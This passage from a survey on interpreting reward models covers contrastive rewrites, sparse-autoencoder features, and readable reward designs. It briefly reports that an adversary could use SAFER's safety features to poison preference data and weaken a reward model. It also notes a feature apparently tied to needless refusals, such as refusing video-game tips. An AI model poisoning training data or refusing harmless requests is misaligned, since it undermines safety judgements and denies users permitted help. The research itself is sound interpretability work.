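Rewriting an answer is the natural way to alter the input to a reward model that scores text. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) varies named attributes of answers to find changes that reverse the model's preference between two answers. This method explains individual comparisons, but a suitable rewrite may not exist for every pair.

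*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures the average effect of one attribute, such as length, on a reward model's score over many answers. A simple way to test whether a reward model favours long answers is to compare the average scores of long and short ones, but if the long answers are also more accurate, the difference combines both effects. Asking a language model to change only the length of each answer avoids this problem, but language models tend to make other changes too, such as correcting typos.

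RATE's solution is to rewrite each answer twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. For an answer y that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

R(y rewritten without it, then with it again) − R(y rewritten without it)

For answers that lack the attribute, the language model does the rewrites in the opposite order. Both sides of the comparison are now rewrites, so the model's usual corrections appear in both and cancel out.

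In one test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. The team added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Based on that rewrite alone, starting with a vowel would appear to lower the score by 2 points. Rewriting the review again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6, so RATE's estimate for this review was 0. Across the whole data set, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the team added more typos, while the estimates from the simple comparison and the single rewrite became less accurate.

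RATE's estimates of the effect of length in leading reward models were much smaller than those from simple comparisons. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mostly a product of how people measured it. One developer had built a model to correct the length bias of an earlier one. RATE's estimates indicate that the correction reduced this bias less than it seemed to and may have introduced a penalty for complex answers. Developers who rely on simple comparisons may therefore try to fix a bias that is mostly in their test data and create a real one.

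The proof that RATE is accurate assumes that unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute. The first assumption could easily fail for length. If a language model adds useful facts whenever it lengthens an answer and drops them whenever it shortens one, the two rewrites will differ in facts as well as length, and the effects won't cancel. Reber and colleagues also acknowledge that people have to judge the quality of the rewrites, and that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivities will affect a language model trained on it.

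RATE requires someone to choose the attribute in advance. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to suggest attributes. The model receives two answers and proposes behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. The team then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the behaviour does explain the difference, the first answer's score should rise and the second's should fall. They use the results to train the language model to prefer suggestions that pass both tests.

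On one reward model, 21% of the explanations from the contrastive method passed both tests, compared with 36% from GPT-4o and 48% from the best trained explainer. For two other reward models, the best results were 41% and 45%. Even after training, most explanations failed at least one test, although a failure can also mean that the rewrite was poor. He and colleagues compare each rewrite with the original, without RATE's second rewrite. If rewriting generally improves an answer, the first test becomes too easy and the second too hard. Requiring explanations to pass both partly protects against this error.

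### Scoring every one-word answer

Rewrites test only the behaviours that a person or model suggests. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this limit by testing every possible single-token answer, where a token is a word or a fragment of text. They used ten public reward models to score each token as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of these models have about 256,000 tokens, so testing every two-token answer on one of them would require more than 65 billion scores.

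Two reward models from the same developer produced very different rankings. The one built on Google's language model Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "freedom" and its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups.

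The team then compared the models' rankings with 1.8 million choices between people, things and ideas that 12,515 users had made on a website. On average, two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order, while a model and the users agreed on about 65%. (These percentages convert the paper's rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.29, ignoring ties.) The users ranked "Black people" around 200th out of more than 7,000 items, but the models ranked it 6,591st on average. A gap this large is hard to dismiss, even though the users were volunteers and not a representative sample.

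A reward model may give a group's name a low score because it penalises any mention of the group. When Christian and colleagues searched for one model's lowest-scoring short answers, "Jews" appeared among them for both the "greatest" and the "worst" thing ever. If the model treated the group as bad, the word should have scored well as an answer to the second question, so a penalty on any mention is more likely. They suspect that training against harmful text is responsible, because words for minorities often appear in the answers that people reject. A health service that trained a chatbot on such a reward might find that the chatbot avoided naming the groups most at risk of a disease.

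The models also tended to give higher scores to more common words, even after the team controlled for whether the words were positive or negative. This suggested that reward models inherit biases from the language models they are built on. However, single words are an unusual test because developers train reward models on full answers.

A follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, confirmed this inheritance using 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The team found the same difference in the probabilities that the original language models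 gave these words before being turned into reward models.

They also trained reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, which still did not close the gap between either model and a third, Qwen. A complete record of the human comparisons therefore does not fully explain a reward model's scores, and an auditor should also ask which language model the developer started from. For the same reason, agreement between reward models is weaker evidence if they all started from the same language model.

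### What people learn from explanations

An explanation can be accurate and still fail to help its reader. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, tested this with three simulated cars trained on known rewards. For example, one car received a reward of 8 for driving in the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for high speed. Participants saw four scenes with each car and then judged which of two behaviours it prioritised.

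Some participants watched videos of what the car did and what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action. Others saw bars that showed how much future reward the car expected from each kind of behaviour. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw only ordinary clips. In the first study, 115 people answered an average of 31% of questions correctly with ordinary clips, 42% with the comparison videos, 45% with the bars and 64% with both. In a second study, 49 people tried all three kinds of explanation and averaged 40% with the videos, 48% with the bars and 63% with both.

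Amitai and colleagues say that the videos alone and the bars alone each did better than guessing. But if each question had only two possible answers, guessing would be right half the time, and only the videos and bars together would beat it. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people's understanding improved significantly only when they saw both saliency maps and reward bars.

People's opinions of the explanations poorly reflected how much they had learned. In the first study, satisfaction averaged 5.4 out of 7 for ordinary clips and 5.3 for the combination, although people who saw the combination gave twice as many correct answers. In the second study, 57% of participants ranked the videos first and 53% ranked the combination last, with one calling the combination too confusing.

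The bars also depend on a reward with named parts. Each car's network had a separate output for each kind of behaviour, which is possible when a person or a language model has written the reward as a sum of terms. A reward model that gives a treatment plan a single score has no such parts to show. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2023) reports that in one experiment, summaries of a system's goals in terms of hand-picked features gave people a good understanding without too much effort, but producing such summaries automatically remains an open problem.

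A hospital or bank that plans to rely on explanations could copy the design of the car experiments. It could train a few systems on known rewards, show the explanations to the staff who would use them, and count how often the staff identify what each system was trained to pursue. A satisfaction survey would not have distinguished the people in those experiments who were right 31% of the time from those who were right 64%.

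## Breaking a reward model's score into internal features

An auditor with access to a reward model's internal activations can try to split its score into parts and see how much each contributes. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a larger network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If the features match things people recognise, such as a warning or an insult, the score becomes almost as readable as a hand-designed reward, but researchers disagree about how often they match.

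### From activity to features

At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a list of numbers, x. Because of superposition, one number on its own rarely has a clear meaning, so a sparse autoencoder expands the list before anyone reads it. Its encoder turns x into a much longer list z, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Each entry of z is the activity of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training minimises

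‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

The first term of the autoencoder's loss is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes feature activity, which keeps most features at zero. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K most active features. No one specifies the features in advance. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which applied the method to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, calls the result an approximate decomposition.

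The earlier example of three features in two dimensions shows why the reconstruction is approximate. Suppose E and D use the same three directions and the constants are zero. If one feature is present, the decoder returns x exactly. If two are present, the encoder assigns each a value of 0.5, and the decoder returns only half of x.

### A feature's name is a hypothesis

A new feature is identified only by a number. To name it, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. They can then test the name by having a language model use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score for this test as the share of correct predictions.

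The first name given to a feature can be wrong. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature whose first name was about expressing knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. The paper's system wrote passages that should activate the feature and similar ones that should not, and the results showed that it responded mainly to informal French. Across many features, a revised name ranked first 64% to 83% of the time, depending on the language model. These figures are less impressive than they look because up to four revised names competed with one original, so a revised name could rank first 80% of the time even if all five were equally good.

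### A score as a sum

Most reward models end with a linear output layer, which multiplies the last list of numbers by fixed weights w and adds up the results. If an autoencoder reads that last list and leaves an error e = x − x̂, the score is

r = w·x = Σ zᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·c + w·e

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i. The quantity w·dᵢ is the feature's weight in the score. The term w·c is the same for every answer and cancels when we compare two of them.

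In this invented example, a reward model scores an answer to a patient's question about a drug. The error is zero, and we leave out the constant.

| Feature (invented) | Activity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about a drug interaction | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Length | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Overconfident tone | 1.0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Score | | | 2.0 |

Length adds more to the score than the warning does. If a shorter answer has the same warning and tone but a length activity of 1.0, it scores 1.0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model predicts that an annotator would prefer the longer answer 73% of the time. The whole difference comes from length, which an auditor could not have known from the scores 2.0 and 1.0 alone.

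The sum is valid only if no further layers come between the features and the output. *IR³* (2026) produces a scorecard of this kind and trains its autoencoder to make the error especially small in the direction that the output layer uses to compute the score.

### SARM builds the features into the reward model

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) removes the error term by computing the score from the features alone. Its system, SARM, uses a weighted sum of the features, r = Σ wᵢzᵢ. The team first trained a TopK autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using 50 million stretches of web text. They used only the activity at the end of each sentence so that the features would describe whole statements rather than single words. They then deleted every layer above the middle, attached the frozen encoder, and trained the lower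 layers and the output weights on 80,000 comparisons. Unlike multi-objective reward models, SARM needs no separate ratings for each quality.

The larger version of SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with six categories. A conventional reward model from Skywork, which also supplied the comparisons SARM was trained on, scored 71.8 with almost twice as many parameters, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. The readable structure therefore did not lower SARM's overall accuracy. Most of its lead over the Skywork model comes from the Ties category, where it scored 79.6 against 71.7. It did worse on safety, at 91.3 against 94.2, and slightly worse on factual accuracy. When the team replaced the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size, the overall score fell to 68.4, so the features carry useful information.

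SARM's sums are much longer than the invented one. Its smaller version keeps 144 features active out of about 49,000, so a full explanation of one score can have 144 terms. The features' names are also uncertain, because GPT-4o wrote each description and graded its consistency from the same passages. Two features, "Calculations and programming" and "General advice", share a passage about reusable code. Another, "Ethical considerations", has a positive weight, which suggests that SARM rewards ethics. But one of its three printed passages is a stock closing line that invites further questions, so SARM may partly be rewarding polite endings. An auditor could test this by adding the closing line to some answers and removing it from others.

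Zhang and colleagues also took the feature most closely associated with safety and multiplied its weight by a constant. The scores of good answers to safety questions rose clearly, while the scores of all other answers hardly moved. This is a convenient way to adjust a reward model, but the experiment shows only where the feature is active, because in a weighted sum a larger weight must raise the score of any answer on which the feature is active, whatever the feature means. The group of other answers also mixed bad answers to safety questions with answers to every other kind of question, which could hide a rise in the scores of the bad safety answers. The team did not train a language model on the adjusted reward, so the effect on behaviour is unknown.

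### SAFER uses features to clean preference data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, left the reward model as it was and used an autoencoder to inspect it. They trained two small reward models on about 102,000 comparisons concerned with safety, and then an autoencoder with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. To find the features that matter for safety, they compared each feature's total activity in preferred answers, h⁺, with its total in rejected ones, h⁻:

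s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

The constant C is the average total activity of a feature, which keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest positive or negative s for relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and the team kept 32 that received a 5. In a check on 500 random features, human ratings matched GPT-4o's more than 80% of the time.

The relevance rating is more reliable than the feature names. Someone who read only the names of features 1472 and 11702 would get both of their roles backwards. Feature 1472, the top feature, has an s of 0.59, so it is more active in preferred answers, yet GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful material. It may respond to refusals that mention the harm. Feature 11702 is titled "harmful or unsafe content", but both its descriptions are about avoiding harm, and one of the rejected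 answers printed with it refuses to give tips for a move in a video game. That feature may reflect needless refusals.

Comparing preferred and rejected answers can also pick out the wrong difference. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on high- and low-reward attempts at reasoning problems. Its features separated the two groups well, but mostly by whether the answer was complete, not by reasoning quality. SAFER's rating step removes some such features, since GPT-4o would probably not rate completeness as relevant to safety.

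To clean the data, Shi and colleagues scored every comparison by how much more the preferred answer activated the safe features, and how much less the unsafe ones, than the rejected answer did. They deleted the comparisons with the lowest scores, which often had questionable labels, and trained new reward models on the rest. The results on the safety part of a benchmark were:

| Reward model | All data | 4% removed with SAFER | 4% removed at random |
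|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 92.3 | 94.2 | 93.0 |
| 3 billion parameters | 94.9 | 96.5 | 94.3 |

General chat scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. A gain of under two points could be partly luck, because in another test, with a dictionary twice as large, the smaller model's safety score was 93.9 after removing 4% of the data and 91.4 after removing 6%. The consistency of the gains is better evidence, since both models' safety scores were above the starting point at every removal rate from 2% to 10%, except for one of two conflicting figures that the paper prints for 8%. The paper also shows that someone who controls a small part of the preference data could use the same features to weaken a reward model's safety judgements.

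SAFER tested whether the reward model uses feature 3389, which responds to refusals and appeals against violence, by multiplying the feature's activity by five. The scores of preferred answers rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety comparisons and 0.02 in 20 ordinary chats. SAFER's autoencoder reads a layer three quarters of the way through the reward model, so the change might not have affected the score after passing through the later layers. The result is therefore more informative than SARM's, where the effect followed directly from how the score is calculated, but it covers only one feature and 40 comparisons.

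### What the features leave out

When a reward model doesn't compute its score from the features, the explanation leaves out the error term w·e. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on a Google language model, and one with about 160 active features reproduced 85% of the variation in the model's activity. In a reward model, the missing 15% might or might not affect the score. Suppose two treatment plans score 2.0 and 1.8, but their feature contributions add up to 1.6 and 1.9. The explanation then favours the plan that the model ranks lower.

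A developer can answer this objection by reporting w·e next to every explanation. This would warn the reader about such cases but would not show what the missing part consists of. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work in which much of the error was predictable from the model's activity, so the error is not just random noise.

An autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activity well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activity, which they created by mixing 3,200 known features into 100 numbers, with about 20 features present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs reproduced 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. TopK, the design SARM and SAFER use, recovered 43%. Every design found mainly the most common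 features. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. An autoencoder trained on a hospital's reward model could therefore miss a feature for a rare disease while scoring well on reconstruction.

TopK sets a feature to zero even if it falls just below the cut-off, so a small change in wording can remove it. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that paraphrasing a text often makes features drop out, and that rare features are the most affected. In SARM, a feature that drops out no longer contributes to the score.

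### Features that split or change between runs

Retraining an autoencoder from a different random start changes some of its features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports an earlier finding that two runs on a Llama 3 model shared only 30% of their features. Stability can also depend heavily on how many features are active at a time. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across runs with 64 active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. SARM's benchmark score stayed between 62.0 and 62.9 when Zhang and colleagues varied the number of active features from 48 to 240. The experiments used different models, but they suggest that a steady benchmark score does not mean the features are stable.

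Features also depend on the size of the dictionary, and a larger dictionary may split one feature into several. In the invented example, length was the largest item, contributing 1.5. If it split into extra paragraphs, long lists and closing remarks, each contributing 0.5, the warning would become the largest item at 1.2. The reward model's score and behaviour would stay the same, but an auditor who read only the largest item would miss the preference for length.

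Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the most detailed response to these worries. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model, and counted how often each feature reappeared across runs. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Many had a match in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never had one. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the layer's activity and predict the next word, while the unstable ones tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. As a group, each run's unstable features covered much the same region of the model's activity as those from other runs, so the runs seem to have divided up the same information in different ways.

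An auditor could therefore rely only on features that reappear across training runs. Training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute, but in *Neighbor Crowding*, statistics from a single run predicted, with an AUC of 0.87, which features were stable. An auditor could also build one autoencoder from the features that several runs share, as Gerasimov and colleagues did without losing reconstruction quality. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) proposes regularizing the weights during training to make features more stable.

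These studies usually match features by direction, which can mislead. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) points out that two features can have the same direction but activate on different inputs, so it also compares what the matched features add to the model's activity on real images.

### Random networks with sensible-looking features

An autoencoder can find features that can be named even in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then had a language model name the features. In many settings, the names for the random networks predicted the features' activity about as well as the names for the trained ones.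 As with the random network for chest X-rays, much of the structure was probably already in the input.

Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract ideas, while features in random networks mostly responded to only one or a few words. They don't conclude that autoencoders fail on trained models. Earlier studies of one-layer language models and chess models also found clear differences between trained and random networks. The objection is therefore to average naming scores as evidence, and an auditor can ask a developer to report the same scores for a random network for comparison.

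Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. This version scored 0.87 for naming and 0.73 on a test that edits facts by changing features, while a normal autoencoder scored 0.90 and 0.72. With tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. The restricted directions could still move a little towards useful ones, though, and reconstruction and fact editing became clearly worse when the team fixed them completely. The team describes its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

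The standard benchmark has problems too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that two of its tests could give worse scores the longer an autoencoder trained. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish four similar autoencoders with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. If a developer claims to have a slightly better autoencoder than a competitor, the apparent advantage may therefore come only from the random starting point of training.

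### When a simpler tool is enough

An auditor who already knows what to look for may not need an autoencoder. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which simple methods, such as linear probes, matched or beat autoencoder features at detecting known concepts. This is unsurprising because a probe, unlike an autoencoder, learns from labelled examples of the concept. *Position* (2025) responds to such results by arguing that autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to label, including ones that bias a model's outputs.

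Yan and colleagues, for example, trained a language model to play the strategy game Diplomacy, with a small reward for each message it sent. Features from a separate model that read the game logs showed that the player had begun to send duplicate messages. While investigating, the team noticed that the player was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A probe for duplicate diary entries would also have found them, but nobody had a reason to train one.

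The same study gives reason not to trust features just because they look useful. Three developers of the game environment judged 85% of the grouped features helpful. But when 32 volunteers had to say which of two excerpts came from later in training, descriptions of these features improved their accuracy in only seven of 12 cases. One description lowered it by 28 percentage points. In the experiments with simulated cars, people's satisfaction with an explanation was also a poor guide to what they had learned from it.

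Neither the SARM paper nor the SAFER paper reports use of its method in a regulated audit. Both teams tested on public benchmarks, and Shi and colleagues mention regulatory compliance only as a possible benefit. A bank or hospital submitting a feature breakdown as evidence would have to preserve the exact autoencoder along with the reward model, because "feature 1472" may mean something else after retraining. It would also have to analyse the version of the model it runs, because companies often compress models to save memory. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) warns that compression can damage features even when perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, hardly changes.

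## Reward functions built to be readable

Saliency maps, rewritten answers and sparse autoencoders try to explain a network after training. The alternative is to build a model that people can read from the start. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions generally call for the second approach. The argument is about models that predict outcomes, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, but most of it also applies to rewards.

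### Rudin's argument

The first premise is that a readable model need not be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful variables. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use for bail and parole, requires more than 130 factors. An algorithm found a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences that had similar error rates on data from a Florida county. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models performed just as well. Rudin suggests that this happens because limited data usually allow many models of nearly equal accuracy, called a Rashomon set, and a larger set is more likely to contain a readable model.

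The second premise is that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one could replace the model. An explanation can even match a model's outputs while using different inputs. ProPublica journalists fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS might use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

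Third, explanations often leave out too much. For one photograph of a dog, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same.

The last two premises concern the people who use the model. A judge who cannot see how a score was calculated doesn't know how to combine it with other facts. COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Complicated models also make mistakes more likely. If a clerk mistypes 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

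Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

### Lost accuracy and opaque inputs

Later work partly supports the accuracy premise. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts a credit-scoring project in which all models with 27 to 36 variables performed equally well. But *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque models were somewhat more accurate. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each variable, do worse when the outcome depends on combinations of many variables.

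Readable models can also take more work to build, as Rudin concedes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets and found that those that explicitly search for a sparse model took significantly longer to train.

A more serious objection to simple reward formulas is that they are readable only if their inputs are. If a formula puts a weight of 0.6 on an unnamed coordinate of a learned representation, a reader can't tell what is being rewarded. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) makes the same point about the inputs to linear models, and Rudin already assumes meaningful variables in her premise about accuracy.

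Named inputs can mislead as well. Suppose a skin sensor's reading rises with both fever and room temperature. The best formula for detecting fever subtracts the room's effect from the sensor reading, so room temperature gets a negative weight. A reader might conclude that warm rooms protect against fever, but the weight only corrects the sensor reading. Room temperature is called a suppressor variable here, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) raises the problem of such variables as an objection to models that people presume to be interpretable.

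The Rashomon argument is also weaker for rewards than for predictions, because two rewards that fit the data equally well can still produce different policies. A developer who replaces an opaque reward with a readable one therefore has to compare the resulting policies as well as the rewards' test accuracy.

Researchers have tried several readable designs:

| Design | What goes in | What comes out |
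|---|---|---|
| Named scores | A network's encoding of a prompt and answer | A score for each quality and a weighted total |
| Concept bottleneck | The same | Concept scores, which alone determine the total |
| Reward tree | Measurements of a situation | A reward and the tests that led to it |
| Reward program | A description of a situation | A reward that anyone can recalculate |
| Reward machine | An event and the current stage of a task | A reward and the next stage |
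| Graded rubric | An answer and a list of criteria | A verdict on each criterion and a total |
| Written reasons | A prompt and an answer | An assessment in words and a score |

### Separate scores for named qualities

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) presented ArmoRM in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It predicts 19 ratings for each answer, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network uses the prompt to set each rating's weight, and the weights are never negative and sum to 1. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0, while the conventional reward model it was built on scored 83.6. ArmoRM did worse on ordinary chat (96.9 against 99.4) and much better on reasoning and difficult chats. It was also trained on additional ratings and comparisons, so its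 readable form may not explain the higher overall score.

The weights change with the prompt because safety matters more for some questions than for others, so no fixed set of weights can describe the model's priorities. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and answer B scores 0.5 and 0.8. With weights of 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, B wins by 0.71 to 0.48. If rewording the question changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, A wins by 0.78 to 0.56. An auditor can read both calculations, but they don't show why the neural network produced those weights.

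ArmoRM's treatment of length adds another moving part. Most of the ratings were highly correlated with verbosity, so the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score v from each one:

R = Σ gᵢ(rᵢ − λᵢv) = Σ gᵢrᵢ − vΣ gᵢλᵢ

Here gᵢ is the weight of rating rᵢ, and λᵢ is the size of its correction. The last term penalizes length, and because it contains the weights, its strength also changes with the prompt. The team chose the corrections to remove the correlation on one data set, so they may be too strong or too weak on another.

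*reward-lens* (2026) measured the point in a reward model's layers at which half of the final score difference between two answers had appeared. In a conventional reward model, this point was consistently about 90% of the way through. In ArmoRM, it came earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair, which the paper attributes to ArmoRM's weights changing with the prompt. An analysis of ArmoRM on one kind of question may therefore not apply to another.

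*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids changing weights by taking a plain average of five scores, each from 1 to 5, for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. An answer that gives a dangerous drug dose but is otherwise perfect could score 1, 5, 5, 5 and 5, an average of 4.2, while a correct but plainer answer with 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3 would average only 4.0. A hospital could see from the formula alone that it needs to add a minimum score for accuracy.

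The five scores are harder to check. In the larger version of ProbeRM, each comes from a linear probe that takes 49,152 internal numbers as input. In tests that damaged answers in one respect at a time, each score fell most when the damage targeted its own quality. This is better evidence of what a score measures than its name, but it doesn't show that the scores are separate. If damage to accuracy lowered the accuracy score by 1.0 and the other four by 0.6 each, the accuracy score would account for only 29% of the fall in the total.

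On RewardBench 2, the larger ProbeRM scored 69.5, compared with 71.8 for the conventional Skywork model in the SARM experiments. The two have different base models, so the readable form may not explain the gap. On a set of 1,000 human preferences, ProbeRM matched the human choice 64.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the best conventional model of similar size.

Using named scores often reduces accuracy because ratings of individual qualities are scarcer than simple comparisons. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) address this in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* by training a single overall score and several named scores on top of the same network. The combination resisted reward hacking better than earlier methods, but the overall score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the named scores. A developer could therefore train with the named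 scores and then deploy only the overall score, which comes with no explanation.

### Forcing the score through concepts

In a concept bottleneck, the final score can depend only on the concept scores. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses ten concepts, including truthfulness, safety and readability. One network predicts a value and its uncertainty for each concept, and a second network sets each concept's weight based on the prompt, as in ArmoRM.

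The experiment tested how to learn the concepts with fewer labels. In each round, the team collected 320 labels, each recording which of two answers was better on one concept. Choosing the labels expected to be most informative improved concept accuracy faster than choosing at random, while accuracy at predicting the overall preference stayed about the same. However, a GPT-4o-based judge supplied the concept labels, and the team calculated the overall preferences as a weighted sum of the same ten concepts. Ten concepts were therefore certain to be enough in this test, but real annotators' preferences might also depend on others.

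A bottleneck can also leak, which means that a concept score carries information about something other than the concept it is named after. This could happen because the labels record only which answer is more readable, not by how much. If the more readable answer leads by 2 points, the usual training loss is 0.13, and if it leads by 4, the loss is 0.02. The network can thus vary the lead with little effect on the loss and use it to encode something else that predicts the preference, such as length. Concept accuracy would not reveal this, since both leads count as correct. An auditor could look for leakage by changing the length of an answer while keeping its readability the same.

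Laguna and colleagues cite 2025 work on measuring such leakage and found a related problem in their own experiments. When they used Llama 3, which had probably been trained on the test data, its representation already tracked the concepts closely and extra labels hardly helped. They therefore relied on an older model released before the data set.

### Decision trees as rewards

A reward tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about a situation, with a reward at the end of each path. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) introduced a way to learn such trees from human comparisons. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) reports that the trees were "broadly competitive" with neural networks on difficult tasks and coped well with limited or corrupted data.

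*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied the method to aircraft handling. The method first estimates the return of each recorded flight from the comparisons. It then assigns rewards to the leaves of the tree, grows the tree by adding questions, and prunes unnecessary ones. Each question uses only one variable because questions that combine many variables are much harder to read.

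Even a short path through a decision tree can suggest a false reason for a reward. Suppose a tree for blocking payments first checks whether the buyer is a guest, then whether the risk score exceeds 0.9. Blocking a guest's payment earns 1 above that score and −1 below it, while blocking an established buyer's payment earns 1 above and 0 below. The path for a guest with a score of 0.95 is "guest, risk above 0.9", which suggests that being a guest mattered, but blocking an established buyer with the same score would earn the same reward. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) reports that paths can contain arbitrarily many redundant conditions like this one. Software can remove them, so an auditor should ask for the shortened explanation.

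Trees also need meaningful variables to test. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) criticises earlier trees for needing hand-crafted features, and trains trees directly on pixels. This extends the method to images, but a test on pixels has no ready-made name like "risk above 0.9".

### GRACE writes the inferred reward as code

GRACE uses inverse reinforcement learning to produce reward functions as code, so it doesn't need the success measure that searches such as Eureka depend on. It gives a language model examples of expert and random behaviour, and the model writes programs that should give high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the others. The search keeps the best programs and gives the model the states they got wrong, and the model revises the code. For some tasks, GRACE also trains a policy on the best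 program and adds the policy's behaviour to the negative examples.

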